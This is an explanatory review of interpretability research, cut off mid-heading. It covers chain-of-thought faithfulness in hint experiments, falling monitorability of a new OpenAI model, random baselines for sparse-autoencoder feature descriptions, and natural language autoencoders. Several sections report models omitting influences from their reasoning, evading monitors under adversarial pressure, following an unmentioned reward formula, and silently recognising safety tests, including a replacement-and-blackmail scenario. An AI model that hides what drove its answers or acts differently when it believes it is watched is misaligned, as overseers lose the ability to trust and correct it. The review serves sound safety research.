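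Sycophancy hints have the highest rate in the pipeline's grading and the second lowest in Sonnet's. If both graded the same 2,034 responses, they disagreed on at least 880 of them. The choice of judge can therefore matter more than the difference between two models. One possible reason for the disagreement is that a chain of thought can mention a hint without acknowledging that it affected the answer. For example, graders could reasonably disagree about whether "The professor suggests D, but let me check" counts as an acknowledgement.

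Hint experiments share a weakness with the original counterfactual test. They usually score only the cases where the model switched its answer, so a model that mentioned every hint would get 100% even if it couldn't tell which ones had influenced it. Reporting how often the model mentions hints that had no effect would fix this and allow researchers to calculate a phi coefficient. Researchers also have to account for switches that happen by chance. If 5% of answers would move to the hinted option without any hint and 20% move with it, about a quarter of the switches have nothing to do with the hint, and a faithful chain of thought would not give the hint as the reason for them.

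*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Every explanation leaves something out, and a chain might accurately describe the steps that led to the answer but not what prompted the model to take them. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to examine option D more carefully and find a good argument for it, which would then be a real part of how the model reached its answer.

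Whether this defence is adequate depends on what the chain of thought is taken to show. If it is taken only as a report of steps the model used, leaving out the hint doesn't make it false. But if a reader wants to know why the model answered D and not B, the hint is part of the answer, because the model would have chosen B without it. Someone checking for undue influence also needs to know about the hint. The paper's own experiments use instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they can't establish how often the more innocent kind of omission occurs in large reasoning models.

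### Monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Developers also read chains of thought, or have other models read them, to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI measures how well this works for its models and calls this monitorability. The GPT-6 Astra system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior".

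OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and has more control over what it writes there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding that the decrease is significant at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning alone doesn't explain it.

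OpenAI ran the tests under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones, where researchers push the model to avoid detection. It bases its warning that models like Astra could evade monitoring largely on the adversarial tests. OpenAI also reports that Astra misbehaves less than Sol, receiving about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the flags came partly from reading chains of thought, Astra's lower monitorability could explain some of the improvement.

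Monitorability is related to faithfulness but differs from it. One incriminating sentence in a chain of thought may be enough for a monitor, even if the rest is inaccurate, and an otherwise accurate chain could omit the one fact the monitor needs. A fall in monitorability is evidence of more omissions of one important kind, but it doesn't show whether Astra's explanations of ordinary answers are worse than Sol's.

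The comparison also can't isolate the effect of size, because Astra may differ from Sol in training and design as well. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers more than once. The experts Fortune interviewed mainly worried that other companies would take the technique further, and did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

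### Whether larger models are more faithful

Siegel and colleagues offer the best evidence that faithfulness improves with scale, since they compared models of many sizes within the same families. Barez and colleagues consider the overall evidence mixed, citing an earlier study in which larger models produced less faithful chains of thought. That study tested whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. A larger model may need the reasoning less because it can answer easy questions without it, but its explanations could still be accurate.

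Scores can also improve while the omissions that matter most remain. Suppose 1,000 changes to the input each alter a model's answer, and 50 of them involve something people would object to, such as an applicant's gender. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Ordinary causes mentioned | Objectionable causes mentioned | All causes mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller model** | 475 of 950 (50%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 48% |
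| **Larger model** | 760 of 950 (80%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 76.5% |

The larger model's explanations are more faithful on average, but the improvement doesn't help someone checking for discrimination. They may be worse off if it makes them trust the explanations more.

There is some evidence that models leave out influences people would disapprove of. The models that Matton and colleagues tested often left gender or wealth out of their explanations, and Siegel and colleagues cite a study of eight leading models that found similar omissions in hiring, lending and university admissions. Some of the omitted biases were familiar, such as race and religion, and others were unexpected, such as a preference based on how formally an applicant writes. But in *Lie to Me*, models acknowledged unethical hints more often than any other kind, according to Sonnet, perhaps because such hints are conspicuous.

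The two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports a modest version of both. Larger models more often mention ordinary causes that a sensible reader would expect, but newer models still leave out causes that change their answers. Nobody has yet shown how these omissions vary with size alone. That would require testing models of different sizes from one family on the same objectionable causes and scoring those causes separately, including how often the explanations cite them when they had no effect. Researchers are also training models to report their reasons more faithfully, which could change the trend.

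For now, a large model's self-explanation is best used the way Ellmer uses it, as a list of possible causes to test. If the explanation omits a cause, that is only weak evidence that the cause played no part.

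## Comparing automatic feature descriptions with random baselines

An SAE for a single layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model can have 73,728 features. Language models usually write and score the features' descriptions. Researchers read only a small sample of the descriptions, so they rely heavily on the scores. They can test how informative a score is by also calculating it for an untrained network.

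### How the labelling works

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual procedure in 2023 for single neurons, and other researchers have since applied it to SAE features:

1. Run the model on a large collection of texts and record where the feature is active.
2. Show a language model some of the texts that activate the feature, and ask for a short description.
3. Take new texts, some that activate the feature and some that don't, and have a language model predict from the description which are which.
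4. Compare the predictions with the feature's real activity. The result is the automated interpretability score.

Step 3 has several versions. In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. This takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use detection or fuzzing instead. In detection, the scorer decides whether a text activates the feature at all. In fuzzing, the scorer is given a text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

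All of these scores compare predictions with real activations, so they are better checks than asking a grader whether a description sounds right. But Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that such scores are entirely correlational, so they don't show whether a feature affects the output.

### A description that is too broad

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, score each description on 100 texts, of which 50 activate the feature and 50 are random texts that don't. Suppose a feature is active only on the name "Spielberg". The language model sees 15 activating texts, all from film reviews, and describes the feature as "film reviews". With invented numbers, this description and a more accurate one might score as follows:

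| Description | Activating texts accepted | Random texts rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The name Spielberg" | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 99% |
| "Film reviews" | 48 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 95% |

The broad description loses only four points because few random texts are film reviews. If the researchers replaced the random texts with 50 reviews of other directors' films, a scorer using the broad description might reject only 3 of them. Its score would fall to 51%, close to chance, while the accurate description could still score 99%.

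The even split between activating and other texts also hides the problem. Suppose only 100 in a million ordinary texts activate the feature. At the rates in the table, the broad description would accept 96 of those and about 60,000 others, so only about one accepted text in 600 would activate the feature.

A score of 95% would not raise any doubts, because fully trained SAEs averaged 90% in one of Korznikov and colleagues' tests.

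### Randomizing the network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted emotional situations, because it made many comparisons without correcting for false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this study and uses "dead salmon" for any case where a method finds an explanation in a system known not to contain what the explanation describes.

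Adebayo and colleagues introduced a similar check for neural networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights parts of an image. The check replaces the network's weights with random ones, which destroys what the network has learned, and then reruns the explanation method. The resulting maps can still look plausible, so a plausible map is no evidence that the method has found what a trained network learned.

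Other methods have the same weakness. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes can accurately recover information from randomized networks, and circuit searches can find explanations in them. Sutter and colleagues also got perfect scores on Pythia models with random weights.

### Feature descriptions for random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried the check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on several versions of each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

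| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomized with embeddings | All weights, replaced by noise with the same mean and variance |
| Re-randomized without embeddings | All weights except those that turn tokens into numbers and back |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Control | The embeddings, with new random numbers every time a token occurs |

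The control uses trained weights, but the same word looks different to the model each time, so there should be nothing to describe.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and scored them, mostly by fuzzing. The score was the area under a curve plotting correct acceptances against false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, and the control scored near chance. Scoring by detection gave similar results.

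The randomized versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained version, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. This is discouraging for using the scores on large models, although even the largest Pythia model tested is small by current standards.

Measures of how well the SAE rebuilds the activations didn't clearly separate trained models from random ones either. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

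$\text{FVE} = 1 - \dfrac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$

Here $x$ is an activation, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average.

Heap and colleagues checked whether their choice of settings explained the result. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text made little difference. On the 1-billion-parameter model, they also tried an SAE with a small fraction of the usual number of features. It was clearly worse at reconstructing activations, but the descriptions of its features scored about the same.

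### Why random networks have describable features

One untrained network had a feature that was active on the word "papers". The language model correctly described it as being about the word "papers" and its use for written documents. In a randomized network, another feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The model described this feature much less accurately, as being about people or entities with authority over something.

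Features like these don't require a trained network. A random network still gives each word its own consistent numbers, so an SAE can find a direction that is active on one word. The control removes this consistency, and its scores fall to about chance.

A short calculation suggests how such structure could survive random weights. Suppose an activation is the sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ has mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

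$Wx = (WD)z$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. A real network also has steps that aren't matrix multiplications. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks might preserve this kind of structure or even add to it, but they did not determine which effect explains their main result.

They did find one measure that separated trained from randomized models, the entropy of a feature's activity over tokens:

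$H = -\displaystyle\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones in the trained models, but in the randomized models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained models had features that were spread over many tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

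High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is meaningful, because the control had high entropy throughout. Entropy is useful only alongside the description's score.

This result means that we can't treat a high average score as evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models. They even suggest that an SAE might be faithfully describing the simple computation a random network performs. The description of the "papers" feature, for example, is true.

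Earlier studies had found larger differences. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that the scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, consistent with the wider gap Heap and colleagues saw in small models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think language may be different because its rare inputs, such as unusual words, tend to have their own meanings. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork may not be rare in the same way.

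### Randomizing the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model as it was and randomized parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions:

$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$

Here $z$ lists the features' activity, and the function $f$ sets most of it to zero. The researchers built three baselines:

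- The Frozen Decoder has random directions that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder starts with random directions and can change them only slightly. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- The Frozen Encoder has random encoder weights, so chance largely determines which texts activate a feature. The thresholds for activity and the decoder still learn.

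Researchers compared the random baselines with fully trained SAEs on several tasks. In sparse probing, they pick the single feature that best separates texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. They then measure how accurately that feature classifies new texts, where guessing scores 0.5. In causal editing, they transfer feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still output French as the language spoken there.

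The table gives average results from three training runs for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | FVE | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

GPT-4o-mini both wrote and scored the descriptions. The average score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. About 30% of the Frozen Encoder's features scored above 0.7.

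No single baseline came close to the trained SAEs on every task, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong. Their summary compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each task. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on FVE, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three runs per SAE, a non-significant difference is also weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. The sparse probing gap was wider at layer 19, where the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.806 and the best baseline scored 0.758.

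The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. A description's score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so it is not very surprising that their features are easy to describe. In the Soft-Frozen Decoder baseline, training can also turn each decoder direction by up to 37 degrees, enough to give it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction that was originally at right angles to it.

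Korznikov and colleagues point out that the limit still makes it practically impossible for a random direction to reach any particular feature of the model. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, sparse probing fell only to 0.637 and causal editing to 0.681. So good results on these tasks don't require accurate directions, but people who steer a model with individual features usually assume the directions are accurate.

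### Data with known features

The directions a language model uses are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions. They gave four types of SAE the right number of total and active features, and counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some feature was above 0.8.

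| Data | TopK | BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| All directions equally common | 99.9% recovered | Almost none recovered (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK) |
| Some directions much more common | 43% recovered | 7% to 9% recovered |

The SAEs that recovered almost nothing on the first dataset still had an FVE of about 0.67. On the second, all four types of SAE had an FVE of about 0.71 and recovered mostly the most common directions. An SAE with an FVE of this size could therefore have recovered almost any share of the directions. The bias towards common directions is a serious problem for someone looking for a rare but important feature, such as one for a shortcut.

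The artificial directions occur independently of one another, unlike those in language. There are also 32 of them for every dimension, which makes them hard to recover. TopK's success didn't carry over to real activations, where its baselines came about as close to the trained version as those of the other types. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

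Later work has found that the scores also depend on which texts and examples the evaluation uses. In a 2026 study by van der Ben and colleagues, cited in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), these choices changed scores more than the type of SAE did, and also changed which features ranked highest.

### Scoring a description without reading it

Chen investigated whether a scorer needs the description at all, using the results of 1,001 earlier fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features. The tests covered 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The activating examples were 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the feature was most active on the middle (ninth) token. A rule that ignores the description and the text, and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share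 of activating examples accepted and the share of other examples rejected. The language models that had read the descriptions scored 0.838.

Neuronpedia didn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia used. If the marks on non-activating examples are instead placed at random, the rule scores 0.880 and beats the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 tests. A rule that only counts the marks avoids this uncertainty and scores 0.969. It works because every non-activating example in a test has the same number of marks, usually more than the activating examples have.

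Similar clues appear elsewhere. The current version of delphi, an open-source scoring program, always marks the same position in non-activating examples, and a rule based on this position scores 0.978. Delphi also reused 10 of the examples it had shown to the model that wrote each feature's description among that feature's 50 test examples. In OpenAI's simulation data, the texts with the strongest activations come first. Predicting activity on the first five gives an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4.

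None of this shows that language models took the shortcuts. GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts. On Neuronpedia, the scorers mostly don't seem to have followed the middle-token rule, judging by the examples where it gives the wrong answer, but there were only 16 of these for each scorer. The scorers' accuracy did rise with the mark-counting rule's accuracy, so they may have used the number of marks as a clue.

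Chen also tested whether removing the position clue would change which features score well, using a commercial model called Jev as the scorer. For 49 features, the scores on Neuronpedia's examples had a rank correlation of 0.73 with those on new texts cut at random points. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, although the new texts also differed in length and in the mix of examples. The correlation is reassuring about the rankings, but the scores themselves probably can't be compared between programs that build their tests differently.

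To check that a scorer uses the descriptions, Chen shuffled them so that each feature had another feature's description. On the new texts, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.194 to 0.019, so both evidently relied on the descriptions. The shuffled baseline can show that a description contains relevant information, but it would not expose one that is too broad. For example, "film reviews" would beat a shuffled description about punctuation marks even if the feature responds only to something narrower than film reviews.

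### Scoring features without descriptions

A low score might mean that a feature has no clear pattern, or only that the language model described it badly. Paulo and Belrose avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the description. In their main test, intruder detection, the evaluator sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. The intruder has about as many marked tokens as the other texts, which should weaken the clue that Chen later found in fuzzing tests.

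The researchers tried this on 56 features from SAEs for SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They did the task themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the texts came from the feature's strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less accurate, but its scores correlated with theirs at 0.84.

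Another test, which needed less compute, used a small model to measure whether texts that activate a feature resemble one another more than they resemble other texts. It performed only slightly better than chance for most levels of activation, and its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the human scores. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the small model gave too little weight to the particular tokens on which a feature was active.

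Intruder detection avoids errors made by the model that writes the descriptions, but it still measures plausibility. Paulo and Belrose call a feature interpretable if a person can intuitively grasp its meaning and so tell which texts activate it, and they treat human judgment as the gold standard. A random network's "papers" feature would pass easily, because a person would see that four of the texts have "papers" marked and the fifth doesn't. The test therefore needs a random baseline as much as the scores for written descriptions do.

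### Treating explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes handling every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated error and a test against alternatives. Researchers would first specify what questions the explanation should answer, what forms it can take and how to measure its mistakes. An explanation $e$ then has an expected error of

$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{the model's answer to } q,\ \text{the answer } e \text{ predicts})\big]$

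where $\mu$ says how often each question $q$ comes up and $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. For a feature description, a question could be "Does this text activate the feature?", and $D$ could be 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The description "film reviews" then has an error of 5% if half the texts are random, and 49% if that half consists of other film reviews. Neither figure is wrong, but readers can't interpret either without knowing $\mu$. Fixing $\mu$ in advance also doesn't ensure that only one explanation has the lowest error, which is the problem of identifiability.

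The next step is to compare the result with what the same method finds in randomized networks. If $T$ is the trained network's score and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores of $B$ randomized ones, the p-value is

$p = \dfrac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$

Suppose the descriptions for a trained network score 0.90 on average, and those for 3 of 20 randomized networks score at least as high. Then $p = 4/21 \approx 0.19$, so the score is not good evidence of anything the trained network learned. With 20 randomized networks, the lowest possible $p$ is $1/21$, or about 0.048.

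*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives three examples with probes, each using 100 randomized networks:

- Probes predicted whether film reviews were positive from the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than in the randomized networks.
- Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat the randomized networks only in BERT's middle layers.
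- Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The baseline kept the trained embeddings and randomized the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better, and by the end the difference was highly significant.

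The choice of randomization determines what a comparison can show. Randomizing every weight tests whether training mattered. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the rest, as in the Pythia example, tests whether the trained layers above the embeddings add anything. Researchers can also shuffle the labels, use a partly trained network, or randomize only one part of the network.

The paper argues that these tests can take little compute, which seems right for probes. SAEs take more because each randomized network needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end processor to train each SAE, so 20 randomized networks would take about 240 hours for a single layer of a model with 2 billion parameters. For the largest models, researchers may have to settle for fewer randomized networks or for shuffled descriptions, which require no new SAEs.

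The proposal doesn't cover exploratory work, where researchers are still looking for hypotheses to test. It also doesn't cover studies of how well people understand an explanation, since those measure something other than fidelity to the model.

### What passing and failing prove

If a method scores about as well on a random network as on a trained one, its score isn't evidence that it has found something the model learned. The individual explanations may still be true. For example, BERT's activations contain information about whether a review is positive, but a random network's activations could contain much of it too, because words like "masterpiece" are in the text. Failing this comparison on average is also weak evidence about any one feature, since a few learned features can be hidden among many that are active on single words.

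A method passes if it scores clearly higher on the trained network than on the random baseline. Its results then depend on something that training produced, at least compared with that baseline. The difference can be highly statistically significant and still small, as it was for the locations of places. Passing also doesn't show that a description is accurate. For example, the description "film reviews" might score far above anything in a random network and still be wrong for a feature that represents Spielberg's name.

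A description can be precise and pass every baseline even if the model doesn't use the feature. Chen cites work by Huang and colleagues in which descriptions with high simulation scores failed to capture how a neuron affects the output. Someone has to switch off the "Spielberg" feature and rerun the classifier to find out whether it affects a review's label.

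## Turning internal states of a large model into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a new text for each activation, so unlike an SAE it isn't limited to a fixed set of features. Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model in February 2026, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a full account in May. Anyone can read the texts, and many are convincing, so users need to know what the texts are evidence of.

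### From an activation to a text and back

An NLA involves three copies of the same language model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the copy under study the target model. Its weights stay fixed, and it only supplies activations. Researchers train the other two copies:

- The activation verbalizer turns an activation into a text. Its prompt asks it to describe a vector and contains one special token. Researchers replace the numbers that would normally represent this token with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. It never sees the text that the target model was reading.
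- The activation reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. It keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the text, and a simple learned function converts its own activation at the final token into a guess at the original.

Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original activation and the guess:

$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\big]$

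Here $h$ is an activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is a text that the verbalizer $AV$ generates for it, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate of $h$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), as researchers do for SAEs. If always predicting the average activation gives an error of 0.50, a loss of 0.325 means an FVE of $1 - 0.325/0.50 = 0.35$, and a loss of 0.15 means an FVE of 0.70.

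### Starting from Claude's guesses

An unmodified copy of the model has never met a middle-layer activation in place of a token, and it writes nonsense when given one. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start:

1. They cut off a text at a random point and save the target model's activation at the last token.
2. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features of the text a language model would need most to predict what comes next.
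3. They train the verbalizer to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

One text about Korean history broke off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Opus 4.5, which had seen only the text, guessed that another model might represent the formal style of a chronicle and the need to complete the title. The verbalizer therefore first learns to write plausible explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

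After the warm start, the FVE is usually about 0.3 to 0.4. The summaries keep their style of short paragraphs with bold headings through the rest of training.

### Training by reconstruction

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes texts for an activation, the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation, and each text earns a reward:

$r(h, z) = -\|h - AR(z)\|^2$

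In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes a group of texts for each activation, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same texts by ordinary regression. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence helps keep the texts readable.

Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the FVE by about the same amount. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

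### What the loss leaves out

The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. If the verbalizer wrote "teapot" for every activation that carries praise, and the reconstructor learned to turn "teapot" into such an activation, the loss would be as low as with the word "praise". In some early runs without a warm start, the texts became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

A readable text can also receive a high reward because of a false statement in it. Suppose the verbalizer describes an activation from the Spielberg review as "praise for Spielberg's *Jaws*". The review never mentions *Jaws*, but training would favour this text if naming the film brought the reconstruction closer to the original activation than "praise for a famous director's film" would.

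*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation faithfully. Chalnev, who independently developed a closely related method, could pick the right activation out of 1,000 from its text 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that he took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle from activation to text and back was working, "not that the descriptions are good".

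A higher FVE doesn't guarantee more useful texts. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* follows NLAs for Qwen3-8B through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Scores on every test rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the texts revealed less about how the model might be solving a mathematics problem and when a book was written, although reconstruction kept improving. The verbalizer may drop such details to make room for others that improve reconstruction more.

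### Information that the model doesn't report

Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the texts are informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried five tasks in which they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. Performance improved over training for all three Claude models they studied, but some gains were small. On one task, Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original input would probably have done well on all five tasks, so they can't show that an NLA reveals anything new.

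In a harder test from the Qwen study, researchers asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. The model received either the document or NLA texts for four to eight activations chosen at random from that document. It was more accurate with the NLA texts for nearly all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The activations evidently carried information that the model did not report when asked directly, though the verbalizer, which is also a trained copy of Qwen, may have inferred some of it.

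This is good evidence about what the activations carry, but not about what produced the model's output.

### Editing a text to change the output

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the reconstructor to turn edits to a text into changes to the model. Their first example was the couplet about the carrot, where the text for the line break mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor then processed the original and the edited text, and the difference between its two guesses gave a direction:

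$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}})$

They added this direction to the model's real activation at the line break, with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\dfrac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$

At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". One completion compared the man's hunger to "a ferocious mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly 50%, and some of the other lines were barely coherent.

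The result shows that the reconstructor turns words into directions that affect the target model predictably. It is weaker evidence that the model had been planning to write "rabbit". A strength of 0.5 means adding something half as long as the activation itself, and a push of that size towards "mouse" might work even if the model had no plan to replace. Repeating the experiment at a token where the text doesn't mention the rhyme would help distinguish the two explanations.

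Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, perhaps because the plan is spread over several tokens or matters more at another layer. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

The other experiment avoids the problem of promoting a word the researchers had put into the text. A user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) contains a formula that rewards even ones. The model almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. Without the formula, it always gives an odd one. The NLA text at the end of the formula includes the fact that even numbers are rewarded.

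The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and added the resulting direction at that one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random direction. Every answer was still a number. The edit contained nothing in favour of odd numbers, so the change is consistent with the model responding to its representation of the reward.

However, the behaviour depends on the size of the reward and on small details of the prompt, and the researchers found that it apparently could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public service. A random direction is also a weak control. Inserting an unrelated negative word would better test whether the meaning of "penalty" matters.

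### Unspoken signs of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than it otherwise would. Researchers can look for this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in a model's chain of thought, but the model may not write it down. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and it decides not to blackmail him. Its reasoning in one transcript doesn't mention a test, but an NLA text reads "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

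To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated texts for 50 random tokens of each response. They counted the whole transcript as aware if a grader found awareness in any of the 50 texts. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so they made three changes that should raise or lower its belief that it is being tested:

| Change | Expected effect on measured awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
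| Evaluations instead of ordinary use | Higher | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations |
| Adding or subtracting a direction for "being tested" | Up or down | Moved as expected on all six evaluations |
| Rewriting test prompts to look like real requests | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations |

On 7 of the 10 evaluations above 5%, the model never mentioned in its own words that it was being tested. Anthropic reports 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

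For comparison, the researchers also checked 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and flagged 2, both conversations about designing evaluations. They treated this 4% as an approximate noise level, but 2 cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. A result just above 5% could therefore be noise, while 26% is clearly higher.

The other two changes have weaknesses too. The direction for "being tested" came from comparing activations on a prompt that announces a test with those on a similar prompt that doesn't. If the verbalizer read activations to which the researchers had added this direction, the rise might show only that it can detect the addition. Rewriting a prompt changes its format as well as its realism. One chemistry question, for instance, became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Several of the decreases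 were also within the margin of error.

Evidence from outside Anthropic supports this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes findings from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested an early version of Opus 4.6. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So it could recognise tests far more often than it mentioned them. This doesn't prove that it had recognised the tests at the time, because the question may have prompted it to notice clues it had missed.

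The NLA results suggest that the model left something out, which can happen without any attempt to mislead. They don't support the claim, in the full headline of The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, that models "are now faking their own reasoning traces".

### Why 26% is not a probability

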